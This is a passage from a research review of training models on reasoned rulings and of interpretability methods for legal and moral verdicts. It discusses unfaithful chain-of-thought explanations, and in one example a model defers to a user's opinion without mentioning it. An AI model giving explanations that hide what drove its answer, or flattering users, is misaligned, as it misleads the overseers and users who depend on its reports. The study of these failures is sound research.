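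Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their reasons were also worse. The constitution forbade serious harm on the ground that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American systems, which doesn't help a model decide whether a particular weapon is dangerous enough to count. The explanations in Li's study dealt directly with the temptations in the tests. Finally, a reason that helps a model interpret a rule in a new situation may not keep the model following that rule when training rewards breaking it.

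### How long the effect lasts

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it rules or principles, and the evidence is mixed on whether the effects of that teaching last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about Anthropic's constitution and then applied reinforcement learning. The improvement persisted, and the models trained on the documents remained better aligned than one that was not. But the reinforcement learning used tasks intended to make the model harmless, so it encouraged similar behavior to the documents.

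OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result with a model similar to o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, including the reasons for their choices. They trained a second copy on a similar number of documents about AI systems that chose to behave badly, and gave a third neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

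The documents had the expected but fairly small effect on multiple-choice questions similar to the stories. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy with no documents. In tests of AI agents, all three had similar average scores. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more prominent, whatever the characters did.

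Li and colleagues used documents that explained the principles behind a particular set of cases, then trained the model on those cases. OpenAI's stories described AI systems in general, and OpenAI did not follow them with examples of the desired conduct. The null result therefore doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, but it suggests that stories containing good reasons are not enough without cases that connect those reasons to the model's own behaviour.

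Unrelated training can also erase the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used documents to teach a model values and found that the documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting data could override the motive a model had learned, although most of its experiments used a single, fairly simple setting and one run each. Developers who teach principles alongside rulings therefore have reason to test the model after the final stage of training and to make sure that later data contains no rulings from an older policy.

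### Reasons have surface patterns too

Written reasons give a model more to imitate, including habits nobody meant to teach. A Google DeepMind team found this when it adapted the methods of Kutasov and Li to Gemini 3 Flash, as described in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the model's behaviour in all four safety tests, which differed considerably from the training data. Training the model on documents beforehand helped in most of the tests, but the team achieved this only after many weeks of failed attempts.

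In one early version, the team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but so many showed the model asking for clarification that it did so constantly, even when someone asked "What is 1+1?" The team explains that if almost every example has the form "in situation X, do Y", a model can reduce its loss by always doing Y. The model had learned to ignore the condition, which is a large part of the principle.

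To find such patterns, the team had a language model read batches of examples, list recurring habits and count them. Opening with sympathy for the user's feelings and opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise each appeared in more than 20% of the data. Retraining without the sympathetic openings reduced their frequency in the model's answers from 26% to 20%, and removing the examples with direct verdicts reduced that habit from 52% to 41%. Neither change affected the model's score on a test of whether it would endorse a user's delusions, so that score would not have revealed either habit.

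Google DeepMind also found that models could recite the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Gemini overused clarifying questions, and a model trained on privacy rulings might similarly overuse a reason, for example by mentioning consent when someone asks for the address of a public library. Adding training cases in which consent is irrelevant and the response doesn't mention it would help prevent this.

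### Reasons written backwards from the verdict

Most collections of rulings contain no usable reasons, so researchers often have a stronger model, called a teacher, write them. In *JPO* (Juris Policy Optimization), Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for about 240,000 Chinese criminal cases. The teacher received the facts and the court's decision, and explained the decision in four steps: the important facts, the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charge and the sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to produce the explanation and the decision from the facts alone.

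A second stage used reinforcement learning with the reward

0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency.

Legal accuracy covers the format of the answer and how well the predicted articles, charge and sentence match the court's. Structure covers whether all four steps are present and long enough. For consistency, the researchers used simple statistics to check whether the articles fit the facts, the charge fits the articles and the sentence is typical for the charge.

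To measure counterfactual consistency, legal experts edited 500 test cases, changing one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The model had to change its cited article, charge or sentence as the law requires. The table gives the scores for a model with 7 billion parameters, along with an ordinary measure of how close its predicted sentences were to the real ones. On that measure, a perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that is 20% too long or too short scores 0.55.

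| Model | Sentence score | Counterfactual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.211 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on step-by-step reasons | 0.422 | 0.61 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuned on reasons written backwards from the verdict, after reinforcement learning | 0.522 | 0.60 |

For the last row, the researchers let the teacher start from the answer and justify it without the four steps. The final model's sentence score was only slightly lower, but it responded correctly to the edited fact in about 300 of the 500 cases instead of about 415. Judged by the sentence score alone, the two sets of reasons would have seemed nearly equivalent.

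Backward reasons can teach very little, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an explanation begins "The extension must be refused because" and then cites something negative from the student's file. The model chooses the verdict when it predicts the word "refused", and at that point it has only the situation to go on, as in label-only training.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the direction of reasoning, because the better instructions also imposed a fixed order of steps, and the reward in the second stage suited that order. Testing explanations that start from the verdict but follow the same four steps would help separate the effect of direction from that of the fixed order.

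The teacher also had the verdict in both conditions. Telling it to reason forwards from the facts discourages the most obvious rationalisation, but it can still choose and interpret facts to fit the verdict. If a court misapplied the law in 6% of its cases, the teacher would probably write plausible justifications for most of those mistakes. A developer could instead have the teacher decide each case before seeing the verdict and send disagreements to a human expert. Discarding the disagreements would remove the court's mistakes, but also many of the difficult cases that a model most needs to learn from.

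The reasons in the paper do not always match even the facts of the case. One worked example concerns a man who broke a neighbour's leg in an argument about drainage pipes. The explanation recommends a shorter sentence because he surrendered voluntarily, but the accompanying case description mentions no surrender. The reward would not necessarily penalise this error, because it does not check whether an explanation is true.

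Legal experts who read explanations for 800 cases also found the reasoning weaker than the verdicts. After fine-tuning, the model scored 0.87 for predicting charges, where 1 is perfect, but the experts accepted its reasoning about the charge only 59% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 0.93 and 77%. These results don't show whether any of the written reasons produced the verdicts.

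### The missing label-only comparison

Kang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the same cases with the verdicts alone, so the rise from 0.43 to 0.61 shows the combined effect of reasons and verdicts. Label-only training might have produced much of it. The edited facts were mostly things like quantities and degrees of injury, which affect the outcome in thousands of training cases, and a model could learn from verdicts alone that more drugs mean a longer sentence. In the experiment with pairs of Chinese criminal cases, label-only training had produced nearly perfect results on new pairs of the same kind.

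The larger rise, from 0.61 to 0.83, came from reinforcement learning, in which three-quarters of the reward depended on the format and accuracy of the decision. Starting with good reasons seems to have mattered, since the model that began with backward reasons ended at 0.60 after the same kind of reinforcement learning. But the experiment does not show what score a model would have reached if it had started from verdicts alone.

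Kang and colleagues compare their models with earlier systems for predicting judgments, many of which learned mainly from labels. On one public dataset, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.908 for articles of law, against 0.833 for the best earlier system. That system was not the same model trained without reasons, so the gap could have many causes. The figures are also questionable. The paper says it averages scores over types of label in this comparison and over cases in its main results, yet the scores it reports for both are identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely with two different methods.

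A study of bail decisions in India has a similar gap. In *IBPS*, Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025) collected 150,430 judgments from five High Courts and fine-tuned two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4. One learned from the details of each case, and the other also received the text of the relevant statutes. Both learned to write an explanation as well as an outcome, so the experiment measures what statutes add to training that already includes explanations.

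| Version | No statutes in the test | Statutes in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47% | 33% |
| Fine-tuned on cases | 65% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on cases and statutes | 79% | 73% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that training with statutes gave the model a deeper understanding of how the law leads to a decision. The accuracy figures support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Courts granted 77% of regular bail applications and 73% of applications for bail before arrest, and they declined 61% of requests to cancel bail. Always predicting the usual outcome for each type of application would therefore be right about 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the mix. The model trained on cases alone did worse than that, and the model trained with statutes did only a little better.

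The model trained with statutes also became less accurate when the test included them, which is odd. If it had learned to apply their text, having it available should have helped, unless the search for relevant statutes often returned the wrong ones. The longer training examples may have taught the model something else, such as which sections of the criminal code usually go with a refusal. Changing the conditions in a statute while keeping its section number would test this, because a model that relies on the number would give the same answer even if the new conditions called for a different one.

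### The same case under conflicting policies

Another way to stop a model from relying on the content of a case alone is to train it on identical cases that get different verdicts under different rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, called Contradictory Example Training, to train a content moderation model with 9 billion weights. The model receives a written policy and a piece of content, and decides whether the content breaks the policy. The same post may be allowed on one platform and forbidden on another, so the training is meant to make the model interpret the policy it is given instead of memorising one.

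For requests for addresses, the training data might look like this.

| Request | Company policy | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants the address of a plumber who advertises it | Give any address that its owner has made public | Give |
| The same | Give an address only with the owner's written permission | Refuse |

If every request appears equally often with each ruling, a model that ignores the policy can do no better than chance, whatever cues the request contains. Neither the word "lives" nor a general suspicion of users helps predict the ruling. This prevents reliance on cues much more effectively than adding a few boundary cases to a file in which a cue still predicts most rulings. The balanced rulings also do little to make the model stricter or more lenient in general.

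Chakrabarti and colleagues report that their model was at least as accurate as leading models of the time in seven areas, including hate speech, harassment and drug sales, despite being about 1% of their size. Most of the leading authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model. The result shows that a small model can apply written policies well, but comparing it with other companies' models doesn't show how much the contradictory examples contributed. To measure that, the researchers would need to train the same model on an equal number of examples without contradictions.

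The method removes cues in the case but not cues in the policy. If strict policies in the training data usually contain the word "only", a model could learn to refuse whenever that word appears. A careful test would pair a request for an address with a policy that is strict about phone numbers but permissive about addresses. It would also include policies by people who did not help write the training data, since the small decision model trained on matched pairs showed no improvement on such policies.

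This training also teaches a different skill from the one many people want when they train a model on precedents. The model learns to apply a principle that is already written down, and it needs the text of that principle every time it decides a case. A developer with a clear policy can supply that text. A court system with a century of rulings and no agreed statement of the principle behind them would first have to write out the competing principles, then decide which verdict each one requires in every training case.

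## What a model's explanations and internal workings show about the rule it uses

Experts need a lot of time to write test cases that separate rival principles. It would be quicker to read a model's explanations of its verdicts, or to look inside the model for the rule. Researchers have tried both with legal and moral verdicts.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer. If a model refuses a request because it contains the word "cell" but its explanation cites privacy, the explanation is unfaithful, even though privacy is a good reason. An explanation that cited the word would be faithful, though the word is a bad reason to refuse.

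*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) cites findings by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues that models often respond to parts of a prompt that their written reasoning never mentions. Researchers can't observe these influences directly, so they test explanations indirectly. A faithful explanation should mention the facts that change the answer when edited, and it should help a reader predict the model's answer to an altered case. If the model relies on its written reasoning, editing that reasoning should also change the answer.

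In law, the reason for a verdict usually includes an authority, such as a statute or precedent. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on the authority they name. They gave seven open models (8 to 70 billion weights) the facts of real cases and told them to name the authority they relied on. The researchers then swapped the authority and kept the facts the same. In human-rights cases, for instance, they asked once whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention (private and family life) and once whether it had violated Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).

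| Material | What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights cases | Article 8 for Article 3 | 31.0% to 58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Criminal procedure for economic activity, as the area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation for another | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| Excerpts citing an earlier US case, with five possible holdings | The earlier case's name for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

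Rewording the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning altered 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so the choice of Article mattered more than wording alone. Across all the tests, the models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. But in the human-rights cases the Article was already in the question, and the models usually just repeated it in their opening sentence.

The rates of change are hard to interpret alone, because the same facts may violate both Articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only cases in which the court had found a violation of one Article and not the other. A model that always applied the right Article correctly would change its verdict every time. The five models in this test did so in 21.4% to 53.3% of cases. Ordinary mistakes explain part of the shortfall. But a model that considered the right Article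 and decided correctly only 80% of the time, with independent errors, would still change its verdict in about 68% of cases. The lower actual rates are fairly good evidence that these models often named an Article without applying it.

The result with "Doe v. Roe" is much weaker evidence, because the rest of the excerpt is often enough to identify the right holding. A lawyer who had never heard of the earlier case might choose the same answer.

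The samples were also small, with about 30 cases for each model and swap. For the model that changed 31.0% of its verdicts on human rights, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13.8% to 48.3%. The researchers also replaced Article 8 with an invented authority that had no legal force. In two of the five models, this changed more verdicts than the switch to Article 3 did. The models might have been reacting to any unfamiliar prompt, but finding no violation of a non-existent law is also a sensible answer, and it would change about half the verdicts in a balanced sample.

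Nearly all the models were general-purpose models not fine-tuned on rulings. The exception was a reconstruction of Legal-Δ, a model trained for legal reasoning. It changed its verdict in 33.3% of the human-rights cases, compared with 26.7% for its base model, a difference of two cases. So it is still unclear whether training on rulings makes a model's citations more faithful.

### Good reasoning and correct verdicts

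In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) studied how well a stronger model reasons. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, the facts of 30 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court decides such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by a legal expert, compared the model's reasoning in 22 of the cases with the court's.

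The model almost always included all four steps, even when the prompt did not list them. The students gave its treatment of the steps average scores between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the prompt, and found the final step the weakest. In a case about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, the court accepted that checking large numbers of such papers would overburden the prison's staff, a practical point the model missed. In one response, the model also wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have been enough for a violation, but the model moved on to the next step, reproducing the form of the test without using the result of each step to decide what followed.

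GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the court's verdict in 77% to 82% of cases, while always answering "violation" would have been right in 77%. The students' average scores for thoroughness were almost the same when the model's prediction was right (4.27) as when it was wrong (4.20), and the correlation was only 0.08. However, only five of the 22 cases were non-violations and most scores were near the top of the scale, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between thoroughness and accuracy.

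The students assessed whether the reasoning was good, not whether it produced the verdict. The model also generated an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt. OpenAI does not release this text, so the researchers could not compare it with the published explanation.

Training can make explanations more faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to write reasoning that lets another model predict its answers to altered questions. In one example, the original model deferred to the user's opinion without mentioning it. After training, it worked out its own answer, stated that it was deferring to the user, and gave the user's answer. Such an explanation would help a developer discover a shortcut, but the model would still be using it.

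### Which past cases influenced a prediction

Judges often explain a decision by citing earlier cases. A network trained on rulings doesn't cite anything, but researchers can estimate which training cases affected a given prediction. The most direct way is to remove one case, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. With 8,000 training cases, that would mean training 8,000 networks. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining:

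influence(*z*, *z*′) = −*g*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *z* is a training case and *z*′ is a new one. The gradient *g* lists how the loss on a case would change if each of the network's weights increased slightly, and the matrix *H* describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. The formula uses *H* and the gradient for *z* to estimate how the weights would move if *z* counted for a little more in training. It then uses the gradient for *z*′ to estimate how that movement would change the loss on *z*′. A negative result means that the training case makes the recorded verdict in the new case more likely.

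In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) used this method to compare networks with judges. They trained four small classifiers on European Court of Human Rights cases and calculated how strongly each training case influenced each prediction. They compared these scores with a narrow list of precedents, the cases the judge had cited, and a broad list of all past cases in which applicants had alleged the same violations.

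The highest correlation was 0.18, for cases on the broad list in which the court had found the same violations as in the new case. For cases that judges had actually cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013. The most accurate classifier (F1 score 0.68) agreed less with the judges overall than the least accurate one (0.64), with correlations of 0.085 and 0.137 respectively. But there were only four classifiers, of two designs, and within each design the more accurate one agreed slightly better with the judges.

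The correlation for cited cases is tiny partly because citations are rare. About 2,000 pairs of cases shared a finding of violation and a citation, out of at least 640,000 possible pairs. With so few, even a network that gave its highest scores to exactly the cited cases would have a correlation of at most about 0.10. The networks were still far below that limit. The figure of 0.18 may have little to do with legal reasoning, because past cases with the same Articles and the same outcome also have the same label, and training on labels makes such cases support each other.

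Citations are also an incomplete record of a judge's reasons, as Valvoda and Cotterell point out, and they reflect only one judge's reasoning. If 50 earlier cases support the same point, a judge may cite just one, and a network that relied on the other 49 would appear to differ from the judge.

Later research has found limits in the method. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions don't exactly reproduce the effect of retraining without a case, and they can miss the effect of a group of similar examples. Removing one of 100 nearly identical rulings may not affect the model, although removing all of them would. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) tested three versions of the method on small language models retrained on controlled sets of data. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but did not always contain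 the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

Even a perfect influence score would not identify the rule. Suppose a training case that refuses to say where a man's former girlfriend lives strongly influences a new refusal to say where someone's ex-husband lives. Both requests use the word "lives", concern a private matter and lack the person's consent, and the score doesn't show which of these similarities accounts for the influence.

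### Which parts of a case mattered

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. LIME, one common method, makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's predictions for them. SHAP averages how much a feature changes the prediction when added to different combinations of the other features, using a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

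In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied both methods to networks trained on Bench-Capon's invented welfare benefit. SHAP revealed a fault in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. The claimant's sex and the patient's status were not among the 20 most important inputs, and distance seemed no more important than noise.

For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, patient status and distance both ranked highly in the explanations. Only sex did not, which seemed harmless because sex rarely affects the verdict. Anyone relying on these explanations would have concluded that the network had learned the rule, but the dedicated tests had already shown that it applied the age and distance conditions badly.

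SHAP did not reveal the fault because it measures how much a feature matters, and two opposite rules can use the same features equally. Suppose the distance condition is the only one, half the patients are in-patients, and half the spouses live within 50 miles, independently of patient status. If a network applies the condition correctly, patient status and distance each have an average importance of 0.25, on a scale where the verdict is 0 or 1. They have the same importance if the network reverses the condition, so that spouses of in-patients receive payment only if they live far away.

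With longer texts, researchers often extract the passages that seem to have produced the model's prediction. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two such methods on a small language model fine-tuned to predict violations at the European Court of Human Rights. MaRC searches for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction with the rest of the text hidden. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and selects the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

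The researchers measured faithfulness by whether the model made the same prediction from the passages alone and whether removing them lowered its confidence. MaRC scored 0.61 on the first measure and 0.78 on the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, so its passages were hardly better than random ones at producing the same prediction on their own.

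A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases without seeing the rest of the text. In nine of the cases for ISR and seven for MaRC, the expert found that the passages didn't support a violation or give enough information to infer one. Many were broken fragments, such as "stated that, based". Passages that another expert had chosen by hand from the same cases were far more convincing, but that expert knew the court had found a violation.

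The methods may have worked despite the experts' rejection. If the model predicts violations from meaningless fragments, a faithful method should extract those fragments. This may have happened in a Russian case about an eviction, where 14 of the 25 fragments ISR extracted contain a paragraph number, as in "agreement . 7 . on". Santosh and colleagues had found that an earlier network relied heavily on paragraph numbers. Much of that problem came from inadmissible cases, which Namazov and colleagues excluded from their data, but the layout of the text might still correlate with the outcome. Alternatively, the fragments may be an artifact of the method. The study can't settle this because it had only ten cases and one expert judging the results.

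### Finding a concept inside a model

Researchers can also look for a principle in a model's internal activity. They often train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a concept from that activity. Zhang and Ashley trained probes for trade-secret factors, but these did barely better than a classifier that used only the wording.

They also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activity as a few active features from a very large set. For most factors, a single well-chosen feature was enough for accurate detection. In the smallest model, however, the same feature was best for detecting both whether a rival could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart and whether the rival had actually done so. The law treats these as separate factors, and a feature that responds to both may indicate only that the passage is about reverse engineering.

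*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) reports a better-controlled search for moral concepts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases that five people had checked. In the moral pairs, one phrase was morally better, such as comforting a crying child instead of mocking one. Other pairs differed in prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence, and some merely described good and bad things. The researchers showed the models each phrase twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by only "is".

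They first examined attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier words to later ones. To measure a head's effect, they recorded its output while the model processed one phrase, substituted that output while the model processed the other, and recorded how much the judgment changed. They had already identified ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral judgments. These heads played the same part in judgments about etiquette or prudence. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other standards was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

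The features that had seemed to represent morality responded mainly to the word "morally", which testing them only on sentences containing that word would not have revealed. When the prompt ended with "morally", non-moral phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, moral phrases activated them only 1% to 33% as strongly as they had with it.

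The models represented which standard was at issue. A probe trained on the output of the ten heads identified the correct standard out of five 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But a probe trained on ten randomly chosen heads did equally well. Since the information was available in many places, finding it in a particular component did not show what role that component played in the verdict.

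Liga and colleagues tested whether the models used this information by removing the activity associated with moral words and measuring the effect on the verdict. In seven of the eight models they tested this way, the preference for the morally better phrase weakened by 2% to 11%, and other judgments weakened less or not at all. Removing the ten general-purpose heads typically weakened moral preferences by about a fifth. These models could recognise a moral question, but they judged it mostly with the same components they used for questions of manners.

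A small effect after removal may understate how much a model relies on a concept, because the model might hold the same information elsewhere. The phrases were also very short, and the researchers did not fine-tune the models on verdicts. In a similar experiment on a model trained on the address rulings, researchers could remove the activity associated with consent and check whether verdicts change in cases where consent was decisive and stay the same in other cases. They could then repeat the test for the word "lives".

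### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by how much a good result establishes about the rule behind a model's verdicts, starting with the strongest.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts in the case and checking the verdict | The verdict depends on those facts in the cases tested | Whether the model also uses cues that nobody varied |
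| Changing the model's internal activity | That activity affects the verdict | What the activity represents, unless controls rule out mere wording |
| Feature attribution and extracted passages | Roughly which parts of the case affect the prediction | How the model combines them |
| Influence functions | Roughly which training cases affect the prediction | Which shared feature connects them to the new case |
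| Probes | The information is present in the model | Whether the verdict depends on it |
| Reading the stated reasons | The model can produce those reasons | Whether they had any effect on the verdict |

Changing the facts of a case is the first test of which rule a model uses, because a rule relates facts to verdicts and this test measures that relationship directly. Dedicated test sets use this method, and Kang and colleagues used it after reasoned training. A narrow set of changes can still mislead. One model scored almost perfectly on matched pairs of criminal cases but later gave guilty verdicts based on an accusation alone.

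The weaker methods are most useful for deciding what to change in a case. If a model explains a refusal by citing a lack of consent, a tester can add consent to the case and see whether the model still refuses. Based on the fragments from the Russian eviction case, a tester could remove the paragraph numbers and check whether the predictions change.
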